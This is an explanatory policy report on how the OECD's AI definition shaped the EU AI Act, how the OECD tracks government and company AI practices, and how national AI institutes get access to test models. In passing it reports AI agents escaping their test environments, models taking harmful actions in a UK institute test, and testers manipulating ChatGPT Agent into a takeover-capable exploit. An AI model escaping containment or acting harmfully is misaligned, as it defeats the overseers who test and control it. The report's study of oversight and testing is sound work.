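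In the simplest account, the OECD revised its definition of AI in November 2023 and the EU adopted it. Two days after the revision, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) relayed a press report that the new wording would inform the AI Act. EU negotiators reached a political agreement in December, and the final Act shares more than twenty consecutive words with the OECD definition. No earlier EU draft contained that passage, so the wording almost certainly came from the OECD.

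Most of the ideas in the OECD's revised definition of an AI system had already appeared in EU legislators' texts. *Defining AI Systems* (Karathanasis, 2023) compares the revision with the position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Parliament's text already included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", but Karathanasis found that it lacked four elements: inference, input, content and adaptiveness. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments and legislates alongside Parliament, had included three of the four in the text it adopted in December 2022.

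| New element in the OECD's 2023 definition | Earlier EU draft that had it |
|---|---|
| "Content" as an output | Commission proposal, April 2021, and EU Council text, December 2022 |
| Inference | EU Council text, December 2022 |
| Inputs | EU Council text, December 2022 |
| "Explicit or implicit" objectives | Parliament text, June 2023 |
| "Physical" in place of "real" | Parliament text, June 2023 |
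| Adaptiveness after deployment | None |

The OECD says it wrote "physical" to match "other international processes". It doesn't name them, but the EU's negotiations are the obvious candidate. Many of the same governments were negotiating both texts, since 22 of the OECD's 38 members are EU countries. The European Commission also takes part in the OECD's work.

The wording can be traced further back to the OECD's expert group of 2018–19, whose longer description of an AI system referred to "machine and/or human-based inputs" and to "model inference". The Recommendation left that part out, but the US Congress copied it into the 2020 law. The EU Council's 2022 text describes systems that work from "machine and/or human-provided" inputs and infer how to reach their objectives. Most likely, then, OECD experts supplied the vocabulary, EU governments reworked it, the OECD turned the result into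 one sentence, and the EU put that sentence into law.

The OECD's effect on the substance of the definition is harder to establish. Pingen (2023) reported in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* that the EU Council wanted to limit the definition to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The final definition doesn't list these techniques, which appear only in the preamble. Adopting the OECD's sentence helped remove the limit, but Parliament's version had no list either, so the limit might have been dropped anyway.

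The strength of the evidence for influence varies with the text:

- **Copied and cited.** The Council of Europe's definition reproduces the OECD's, and the explanatory report names the source.
- **Copied without citation.** The AI Act's preamble calls for close alignment with "international organisations" and does not name the OECD. The shared wording is too long to be a coincidence. The US law of 2020 also belongs here, and so do Colorado's and Texas's, though Texas's debt may be to Colorado.
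- **Cited as one influence among several.** The Council of Europe lists the OECD Recommendation among seven instruments that the treaty's negotiators took into account, beside texts from UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. Nothing in the list shows which of them shaped a given article.
- **Resemblance.** South Korea's definition has the OECD's structure and several of its terms, but its own arrangement. Borrowing is likely, and the wording can't show whether it came directly from the OECD or by way of the EU.

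### Whether the Principles changed national policy

When a text copies the OECD's definition of AI, the distinctive wording is good evidence of OECD influence. The OECD's principles are not distinctive, so a national strategy's call for transparent and accountable AI may come from the OECD or may reflect what almost everyone was writing at the time.

The OECD's values were already common in AI ethics documents before governments adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) systematically reviewed 84 such documents, collected by April 2019, and found transparency in 73, fairness or justice in 68, and responsibility in 60. Companies and government agencies had each written about a fifth of the documents. These findings support the view that the Recommendation recorded an existing consensus, although the study covers only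 ethics guidelines, not national strategies or laws.

Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, compared 36 prominent documents, including the OECD's and the G20's. They sorted the contents into eight themes, such as privacy, accountability and human control, and found that the more recent documents tended to cover all eight. Either the OECD's influence or the writers' reading of one another could produce this convergence, and comparing the texts can't distinguish between the two.

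The OECD principles probably had little influence on the earliest national AI strategies, since Canada and Japan published theirs in 2017 and France and Germany in 2018, before the principles existed. They could have influenced later strategies. In 2024 the OECD concluded that the Recommendation had become a "significant and useful international reference" for national policymaking, but the OECD was judging its own work, and a government can refer to a text without having changed its plans because of it.

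A better test would compare drafts of a government's strategy from before and after it adhered to the OECD principles, or compare countries that adhered late with similar ones that never did, following both over time. Either comparison could still mislead, because governments choose whether to adhere, and those that do probably already liked the principles. On present evidence, the OECD's effect on the wording of laws is well established, at least for one definition. Its effect on what governments decided to do about AI is plausible but much less certain, and was probably small for the values in the first five principles.

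## How the OECD tracks what governments and companies do

Much of the evidence on how governments apply the Recommendation comes from the OECD's own tracking. Since 2020 the OECD has surveyed governments about their AI policies, and since 2025 it has published companies' accounts of how they manage AI risks. Most of this information comes from the governments and companies themselves. The main exception is the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news reports.

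### What governments have to report

The Recommendation instructs the Digital Policy Committee to report to the Council on how Adherents are implementing and publicising the text and whether it is still relevant, but it doesn't require any government to report. The clause as now published requires a report within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that. After the report due by May 2029, the committee could therefore wait until 2039 to deliver another. Ten years is a long time to go without a report, given that ChatGPT appeared during the first five-year interval.

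The committee consists of delegates from the governments it reports on. They are free to criticise one another, but the clause doesn't call for a separate assessment of each country, and their 2024 report mentions individual countries mostly as good examples.

The committee can report more often. It approved stocktakes in 2021 and 2023. According to the OECD, the 2023 stocktake covers national strategies, the bodies that oversee them and the different ways countries regulate AI.

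### The 2024 report to the Council

By January 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, according to the OECD. Only a few countries had one in 2017. The committee concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation, and it treated the large number of policies they reported as a sign of commitment.

The number of strategies is weak evidence for that conclusion. Governments had other reasons to write them as AI became more important to their economies, and a government can adopt a strategy that changes little. The committee also found that few Adherents had any way to monitor and evaluate their strategies, naming Canada as one that did. Most therefore couldn't tell the OECD whether their strategies had worked.

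The report's treatment of jobs has the same weakness. Provision 2.4 asks governments to support workers whom AI displaces. The report's examples include Australian PhD scholarships, South Korean textbooks on AI ethics and a Singaporean guide to redesigning jobs, but none of these shows that anyone who lost a job to AI got help. To its credit, the committee concluded that governments had done little to monitor AI's effects on the labour market and needed to do more.

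Governments gave stronger evidence when they named specific documents, which anyone can look up. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye reported that their national strategies draw on the Principles. Denmark and Ireland worked the Principles into guidelines for their public sectors, and Mexico used them as a reference for advice on personal data. However, a reference to the Principles doesn't prove that the Principles changed the policy.

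In December 2023 the committee also asked governments what adhering had done for them. Possibly fewer than half of the Adherents answered. Most of those that did described positive results, and a few were neutral. Some wanted the OECD to set up ways to monitor and benchmark progress.

### The policy database

The OECD's main tool for tracking governments is a public database of national AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new policies through a structured survey. Each entry describes a policy and can include its budget and target groups. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from Adherents and the EU. A newer tool called GAIIN has made this information easier to submit and follow, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page.

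The database is good for finding examples. An official who is drafting rules for trials of medical AI can look up how other countries did it. It is much less useful for comparing how much governments are doing, because the number of entries depends on how each government divides up its work. One government may list a training programme with ten courses as a single initiative, while another lists each course separately.

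Some of the OECD's other studies are more detailed. *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on surveys of and interviews with policymakers in EU member states. The OECD has also reviewed individual countries. In its review of Germany, it praised the government's early strategy and pointed out room for improvement. Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, announced the review in a press release titled *OECD Deems Germany "Global Leader" in Artificial Intelligence*, which suggests that a government might welcome a review partly for the good publicity.

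### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) published a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, on 19 February 2026. It uses 28 indicators to score countries on the five recommendations to governments. So far it covers only OECD members, not other Adherents such as Singapore and Brazil.

In its technical paper, the OECD (2026) explains how it combines the indicators. It first makes the data from different sources comparable and estimates missing values. It then converts the indicators to a common scale, since sums of money and numbers of researchers can't be added together directly. Finally, it weights each part and combines them.

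The choice of weights can change a country's rank. Suppose country A scores 90 out of 100 on research and 40 on skills, while country B scores 60 on both. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 60. If skills count double, A falls to about 57 and B leads. Estimating missing values adds more uncertainty, because a country that doesn't collect some of the data gets a score based partly on a guess. The OECD tested how sensitive the results were to choices like these.

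The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between the Index's components, so a country's overall score is a poor guide to how it does on any one recommendation.

The OECD presents the Index both as a measure of national AI capabilities and as a way to track implementation of the Recommendation. But a country's capabilities may not reflect how closely it has followed the Recommendation, because they also depend on its size and wealth. A large, rich country may have excellent AI research without having followed any OECD advice.

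A larger gap is that the Index leaves out the five principles for AI actors. A country could score very well by funding research, building data centres, training its workers and joining every international working group, even if its hospitals used diagnostic systems that nobody could override. These five principles are what most people mean by "the OECD AI Principles", and they contain nearly everything the Recommendation says about safety. The omission is understandable, since governments know far more about their own research spending than about how thousands of organisations run their AI systems. The OECD built the Index in modules so that it can add indicators later, and it plans to extend coverage to all members of the Global Partnership on AI.

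### How the OECD reviews governments on bribery

The OECD examines governments much more closely under its Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which requires countries to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. A working group of the member countries reviews each member in turn, with officials from two other countries leading the review. They send questionnaires, then visit the country to interview prosecutors, judges, companies and civil society groups. The working group adopts and publishes a report with recommendations, which the country under review can dispute but not veto.

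| | AI Recommendation | Anti-Bribery Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Political commitment | Binding treaty |
| Whom the OECD assesses | Adherents as a group | Each country separately |
| Main evidence | What governments report | What governments report, plus interviews during a visit |
| Role of the government concerned | Helps to approve the report | Can't block criticism of itself |
| Follow-up | The next general report, up to ten years later | The country usually reports back within two years |

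This kind of review can embarrass a government. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia. The working group then repeatedly and publicly criticised Britain's outdated bribery law, and Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The OECD's pressure was probably one of several reasons.

The treaty's legal force explains only part of the difference. The same working group also reviews countries against a non-binding OECD recommendation on bribery, and the OECD's regular economic surveys examine every member's policies without a treaty. The wording of the AI Recommendation is a bigger obstacle to this kind of review. Examiners can find out whether a country has made foreign bribery a crime and how many people it has prosecuted, but they would struggle to decide whether a government had failed to "consider" long-term public investment in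 AI.

Some provisions are concrete enough to review, though. Examiners could ask whether a government lets companies test AI systems in a controlled setting, or whether people who lose their jobs to AI qualify for support. They could visit the country, interview trade unions and companies, and publish their findings. Peer review would not guarantee results, since some parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention have gone many years without convicting anyone of foreign bribery. But it would add evidence from people other than the government's own contact point.

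### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The OECD collects reports from companies because the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, asked it to. G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and by December they had endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It asks them to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and during deployment.
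2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Publicly report what their systems can and can't do, and what they are suitable for.
4. Share information about incidents with governments, researchers and one another.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible.
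8. Prioritise research on reducing risks to society, safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and disease.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they use.

The code is more specific than the OECD's principles, but it also sets no thresholds. A company has to evaluate its risks, for instance, but may decide for itself which are acceptable.

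In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring, with the OECD's help, how companies apply the code. That summer, the OECD tested a draft questionnaire on 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The final version opened in February 2025.

That version had 39 questions, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. The questions fall under seven themes that cover the 11 actions: risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; transparency reporting; organisational governance and incident management; content authentication; research and investment; and advancing human and global interests. Under content authentication, for example, an organisation explains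 how it tells users that content is AI-generated.

Almost any organisation that builds or uses AI can take part. The framework is for "advanced" systems, but the OECD defines these in nearly the same words it uses for ordinary AI systems. The organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI or in another Adherent to the Recommendation, so companies based in China cannot take part.

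### What the OECD checks before publication

Under the first version's rules, the OECD checks that the organisation is based in an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but OECD staff "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". If a company writes that it hires outside experts to attack every model before release, the staff confirm that the answer is there and that any link opens, but don't ask for the experts' names or findings.

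The organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the full report and lists the organisation on its website, with a disclaimer that the listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, gives information it knows to be inaccurate, or acts in a way that doesn't match its report. The last two grounds give the promise some formal force. But the OECD doesn't check the substance of reports, so somebody else would have to discover the mismatch, and a removed company would lose only its place on a web page. Complaints about companies' conduct go through a separate OECD procedure.

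### The 25 reports of 2025

The OECD published 25 reports in the first year. Bogen and colleagues list 24 of them, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral are not among the 24.

The other participants included telecommunications companies, a consultancy with fewer than ten employees and a South Korean preparatory school. Microsoft filed the longest report, at 60 pages, while the school's ran to 14 and Anthropic's to 10. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, filed 43 pages but marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

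The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* compares the approaches organisations described in 20 of these reports. When it published the analysis, the OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may well be true, but the evidence was the developers' own accounts. The analysis can show that many companies report adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but not how well they do it.

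### The redesign and the 31 reports of 2026

The OECD (2026) launched a second version on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The questionnaire now distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that only use them, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. Several questions combine tick boxes with free text, and new questions cover AI agents. The OECD (2026) expected the simpler process to help small and medium-sized companies in particular.

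More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version. They included Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had reported in 2025, as well as Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, which were not among the 24. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list of pledges.

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organisations that pledged to report had not done so by then. OpenAI and Mistral are on the list of pledges, but that doesn't show that either has reported. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but it will now include any that arrive by 15 January 2027. Participation has still grown, since the first version attracted fewer than 31 reports in its first year.

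The new questions on agents produced the most interesting results so far. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Of those 26:

- 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from agents.
- 16 describe how they cover agents when managing risks over a system's life.
- 8 assess risk for the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that the agent can reach.

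The last of these practices matters because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An agent that can only read a calendar might at worst misreport a meeting. If a company connects the same agent to its payment system, a similar mistake could send money to the wrong account. Tests of the model alone could miss this difference. One very small firm reported that it checks which "connectors and tools" each AI product can reach, so a company doesn't need a large safety team to do this.

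These numbers probably make companies in general look more careful than they are. Organisations that volunteer to describe their risk management are likely to have more of it than those that don't. Even in this group, six of the 26 reported no specific practice for identifying agent risks, though some may have one they didn't describe.

### How much an unverified report is worth

Participation is voluntary, companies report on their own practices, and nobody checks the substance of what they report. A company with poor practices can decline to take part, but so can one with good practices that sees no benefit in reporting, so a company's absence doesn't reveal much about it.

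Bogen and colleagues found that most of the 2025 answers were high-level and hard to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most didn't distinguish clearly between what they already did and what they planned to do. The answers fell short partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. A company could answer a privacy question by confirming that it had a privacy policy, without explaining how it removed personal details from its training data.

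Some of the companies best able to give details were among the vaguest. Some model developers mostly linked to documents they had published elsewhere. This saves work, but if a company later edits or deletes a linked page, nobody can compare its answers from one year to the next.

Supporters reply that the reports make companies easier to compare, help them learn from one another and let one document serve many audiences. The case for comparability was weak in the first round. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied, 13 described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could have found information in one report that was missing from the other. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* concedes that comparability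 was "sometimes limited". The tick boxes in the second version should help, but only by making companies' claims easier to count.

The evidence that reporting leads to learning is better, especially for learning inside the companies. According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants found that preparing a report helped with internal coordination. This is believable, because someone who has to write down who can stop a risky release may discover that nobody has that job. Companies can benefit in this way even if outsiders don't trust the report.

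Companies seem less keen on comparisons that could embarrass them. Bogen and colleagues recount that researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and consulted other interested parties, and met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. A ranking would reward companies with good practices, but it would also show which companies came last.

The argument about audiences comes mainly from companies that operate in many countries. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, a business software company that took part in both the first round and the redesign, makes it in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Goldman sees conflicting national rules as the main obstacle to responsible use of AI and wants a common framework to reduce the confusion. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* likewise argues that the questionnaire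 complements the EU's AI Act. A company can save drafting time by reusing text from its report, but the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

The reports are useful mainly as a record of what companies are willing to state in public. A specific claim carries some risk for the company. If a developer writes that outside experts test every model before release, a former employee or a journalist may be able to show that one model was not tested. A claim to "take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove in this way. More specific questions would therefore make the reports more useful even if the OECD never checked an answer. Bogen and colleagues also recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report someone has independently audited, who did it and what they found.

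### Tracking incidents

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor does not depend on companies' willingness to report. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An agent's escape from its test environment would therefore usually be a hazard if it caused no harm.

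The monitor's software searches the international news media for articles that describe harm or danger from AI and groups those about the same event into a single entry. The OECD started with news reports because organisations don't publicly disclose many incidents. It also wanted real cases to check its definitions against.

News coverage has biases of its own, and the monitor inherits them:

- A mistake by a famous chatbot gets more attention than a similar mistake by a little-known company's hiring software.
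- Events in countries with a large press, or in widely read languages, are easier to find.
- Some harms are hard for anyone to see. A person whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit may never learn that AI was involved.
- Journalists can get the facts wrong, and early reports may blame AI for something that a person did.

These biases make trends hard to interpret. If newspapers cover one in 50 harmful AI errors one year and one in 25 the next, the number of entries will double even if the number of errors stays the same. A rise in entries could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest, and the monitor's data alone can't show which. The monitor is more useful as a collection of cases than as a measure of how dangerous AI has become.

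The monitor can still record incidents that company reports leave out. The OECD's December 2026 post on agents escaping their test environments linked to a monitor entry and named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had described their risk management to the OECD in 2025, but their reports covered practices and gave few numbers, so readers probably could not learn from them how often such escapes occurred.

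The OECD has also designed a common format for reporting incidents, to get information that journalists don't have. It published the proposal on 28 February 2025, according to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the sector and the AI system involved. Countries can adapt the format to their own laws.

A shared format would be most useful when the same fault appears in several places. For example, hospitals in Canada and Japan might use the same transcription software, which sometimes invents symptoms in patients' notes. Regulators in the two countries could see that they share a problem if they recorded the system, the task and the type of harm in the same way, but they might never connect the cases if one filed them under medical error and the other under software failure.

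The format doesn't require anyone to report. The Hiroshima code calls on companies to share information about incidents, and a declaration issued in Paris in November 2026 also called for incident sharing, but a company that wants to keep an incident quiet needs a stronger reason to report it, such as a national law. Reports required by law would contain details that news articles usually lack, such as the model version and the safeguard that failed. They would also be biased, since companies have an interest in describing their failures as minor. Regulators could check for this by comparing the reports with the monitor and asking about events that made the news but that no company had reported.

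## What national AI institutes may do and how they get access to models

A national AI institute can test how a new model behaves under hard tests, which company reports and news articles seldom show. In nearly every country, though, it needs the developer's permission to test a model that isn't public. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can order a company to provide access.

### The institutes compared

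The table covers the ten members of the Network and Germany's planned institute. The figures for the smaller institutes come from their governments' announcements, mostly made at launch, so some are probably out of date.

| Institute | Host | Legal basis | Money or staff | Main work | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Science ministry, as of August 2026 | No law of its own | Roughly $80 million a year | Tests frontier models for serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks | No |
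| US | NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department decision | $10 million a year | Tests for national security risks and helps industry write voluntary standards | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision and the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | **Yes: it belongs to a regulator** |
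| Japan | A public IT agency under the economy ministry | Government decision | A few dozen staff in 2025 | Writes guides to evaluation | No |
| South Korea | A public research institute under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | About 30 staff planned at launch | Evaluation research and policy support | No |
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for the host centre, from 2022 | Research on testing and safe design | No |
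| Canada | Innovation ministry | Government programme | C$50 million over five years | Funds and carries out safety research | No |
| France | The prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision, with no separate legal entity | Staff of existing public bodies | Coordinates those bodies' evaluation work | No |
| Australia | Industry department | Government programme | A$29.9 million | Tests models and advises regulators | No |
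| Kenya | ICT ministry | No law of its own | No separate budget known | Takes part in the Network | No |
| Germany (planned) | Undecided in September 2026 | National Security Council decision, June 2026 | Undecided | Will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models | Undecided |

The British figure is an estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the American institute's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A supporter of a bill to strengthen the US institute, quoted by the Office of Senator Todd Young, claimed that the British institute has ten times the staff and ten times the money. By either account, the United States, which has most of the leading developers, spends far less on its institute than Britain does.

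Britain's institute may also have moved to a different department. In August it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). By October the government had reorganised its departments, and the Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute and a new department for digital policy and culture.

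The EU AI Office is in the Network because it evaluates models, but it is also part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The office can order an evaluation only if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating a risk on a European scale. The Act doesn't require every new model to pass a government test before release.

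A country can also give powers to a ministry instead of its institute. South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than most because the AI Basic Act provides for it, but the Act gives the power to investigate companies to the science minister.

### The US institute's duties and legal basis

The US institute has had three names in under three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for artificial intelligence of any kind, so the new name doesn't mean that the institute tests only superhuman systems.

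No statute establishes the US institute. The Commerce Department created it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Commerce Secretary can change its tasks. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026), but an appropriation neither guarantees that the institute will exist next year nor fixes its tasks.

Members of both parties have tried to establish the institute in law. In February, Senators Young and Cantwell announced that they had reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). In June, the House science committee unanimously backed another bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days of enactment (House Science Committee, 2026).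 The institute was still operating under its administrative name in November, which suggests the House bill had not become law.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's current duties. The institute is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with adversaries' systems, looks for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

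The institute's last duty is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies", and to help NIST staff ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This is in tension with its membership of a network that is meant to agree on methods. The institute could still agree with other members on something like how to report uncertainty in a test score, but it has a reason to resist a shared method that foreign regulators could easily turn into a requirement for American companies.

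A different agency handles some of the most sensitive testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ordering national security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention the institute, and it names the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, only as one of the officials to consult.

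Under its own terms, the order also can't be used as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The US government can still stop a release, however. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The institute was only peripherally involved in these decisions, even though its parent, the Commerce Department, formally made the one on Mythos and Fable. The institute therefore has the testing expertise but doesn't control the government's means of coercing developers.

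Outsiders can't check how the NSA's process works. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time and money, but the centres don't depend on funding from the developers and already have secure facilities.

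### One test, from agreement to publication

The testing of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 is an example of voluntary access. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released that July, operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI described the tests in September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*.

1. **Agreement.** The US institute had signed an agreement with OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI also had a voluntary arrangement with the British institute.
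2. **Access.** The American testers got early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The British testers worked on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them unpublished details of those safeguards and versions of its systems with some protections removed.
3. **Time.** OpenAI's account gives no fixed testing period. It describes the British work as continuing across several products.
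4. **Report.** The institutes took their findings to OpenAI first. The Americans had found two new security flaws which, combined with a way of manipulating the agent, could have let an attacker take control of the computer it was using. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British team sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.
5. **Publication.** OpenAI published its summary about two months after the product's release. It chose what went into that summary, and no law required a fuller one.

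The American testers had access before release, but they found their two flaws in a product that customers could already use. Early access probably helped them find the flaws sooner, since they already understood the system. If a company in such a case mentioned only "pre-release testing by the US government", the statement would be true but would omit the most important fact, that the testers found the flaws after release.

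The time testers are given matters as much as the access. Testers who have a week may spend most of it getting their tools to work with a new model, which leaves little time to find out everything it can do. The American order sets a maximum of 30 days, so developers can offer fewer.

Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that three more companies have since agreed to American testing. However, agreeing to testing does not commit anyone to publishing the results. The executive order makes access under its framework subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Some of these are reasonable, because a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals too. But the same terms could keep an embarrassing result from the public.

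### Does dependence on companies make institutes timid?

Wählisch (2026) argues in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute can't meaningfully test a proprietary model without the developer's help, and that a developer that dislikes the institute's criticism can stop helping. The developer also gains from the relationship, because it can write in a model report that a government institute tested the model, without disclosing what the institute found, what the developer changed, or whether the institute thought the changes were enough.

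The second half of this argument is easier to support. A model may look safer to a reader who learns only that an institute tested it, even though the reader can't tell how many problems the institute found or how much time it had for testing.

The first half is harder to test, because outsiders cannot see criticism that an institute decided not to publish. The American institute's record partly fits the argument. NIST lists published assessments of several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the institute could not lose access by criticising them. But it also has explicit orders to assess adversaries' systems, which would explain the same pattern even if fear of losing access played no part.

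Britain's institute provides some evidence on the other side. In August 2026 it publicly named Anthropic and OpenAI, which it depends on for access, as the developers of models that had misbehaved in one of its tests, and gave the number of harmful actions by each. But the institute could hardly have kept quiet, since it had its own mistakes to explain, and it did not judge whether either company should have released its model.

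Defenders of voluntary access can reply that a company that wants a test to succeed will provide things an official might not know to demand. The British institute, for example, can switch off developers' misuse filters because it is what AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls a "trusted testing partner". A test with the filters on mostly measures the filters, so switching them off lets testers see what the model itself can do, which matters if someone later steals it or finds a way past its protections. Unpublished details of OpenAI's safeguards similarly helped testers decide where to attack.

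I find this reply convincing as a defence of cooperation, but it doesn't show that institutes should have no powers.

A company can give a regulator more than the law demands, and may be more willing to if refusing would only lead to a formal order. The stronger worry is that companies will become more guarded, because an engineer who tells a research partner about a weakness may hesitate to tell an official who can punish the company for it. The EU AI Office's powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet on which effect is larger.

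In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, British testing could remain voluntary, with a legal power in reserve.

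### How governments redirect institutes

The two best-known institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's was the first, becoming the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had included bias and misinformation in the institute's list of risks in 2023. The institute continued its research on loss of human control, so the change narrowed its work but did not replace it.

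The American change, in June 2025, was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the renamed body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Its new mission gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. But Knowledge Hub Media notes that the body stayed inside NIST and kept many of its core functions. Its tests for cyber and biological risks would also have fitted the old name.

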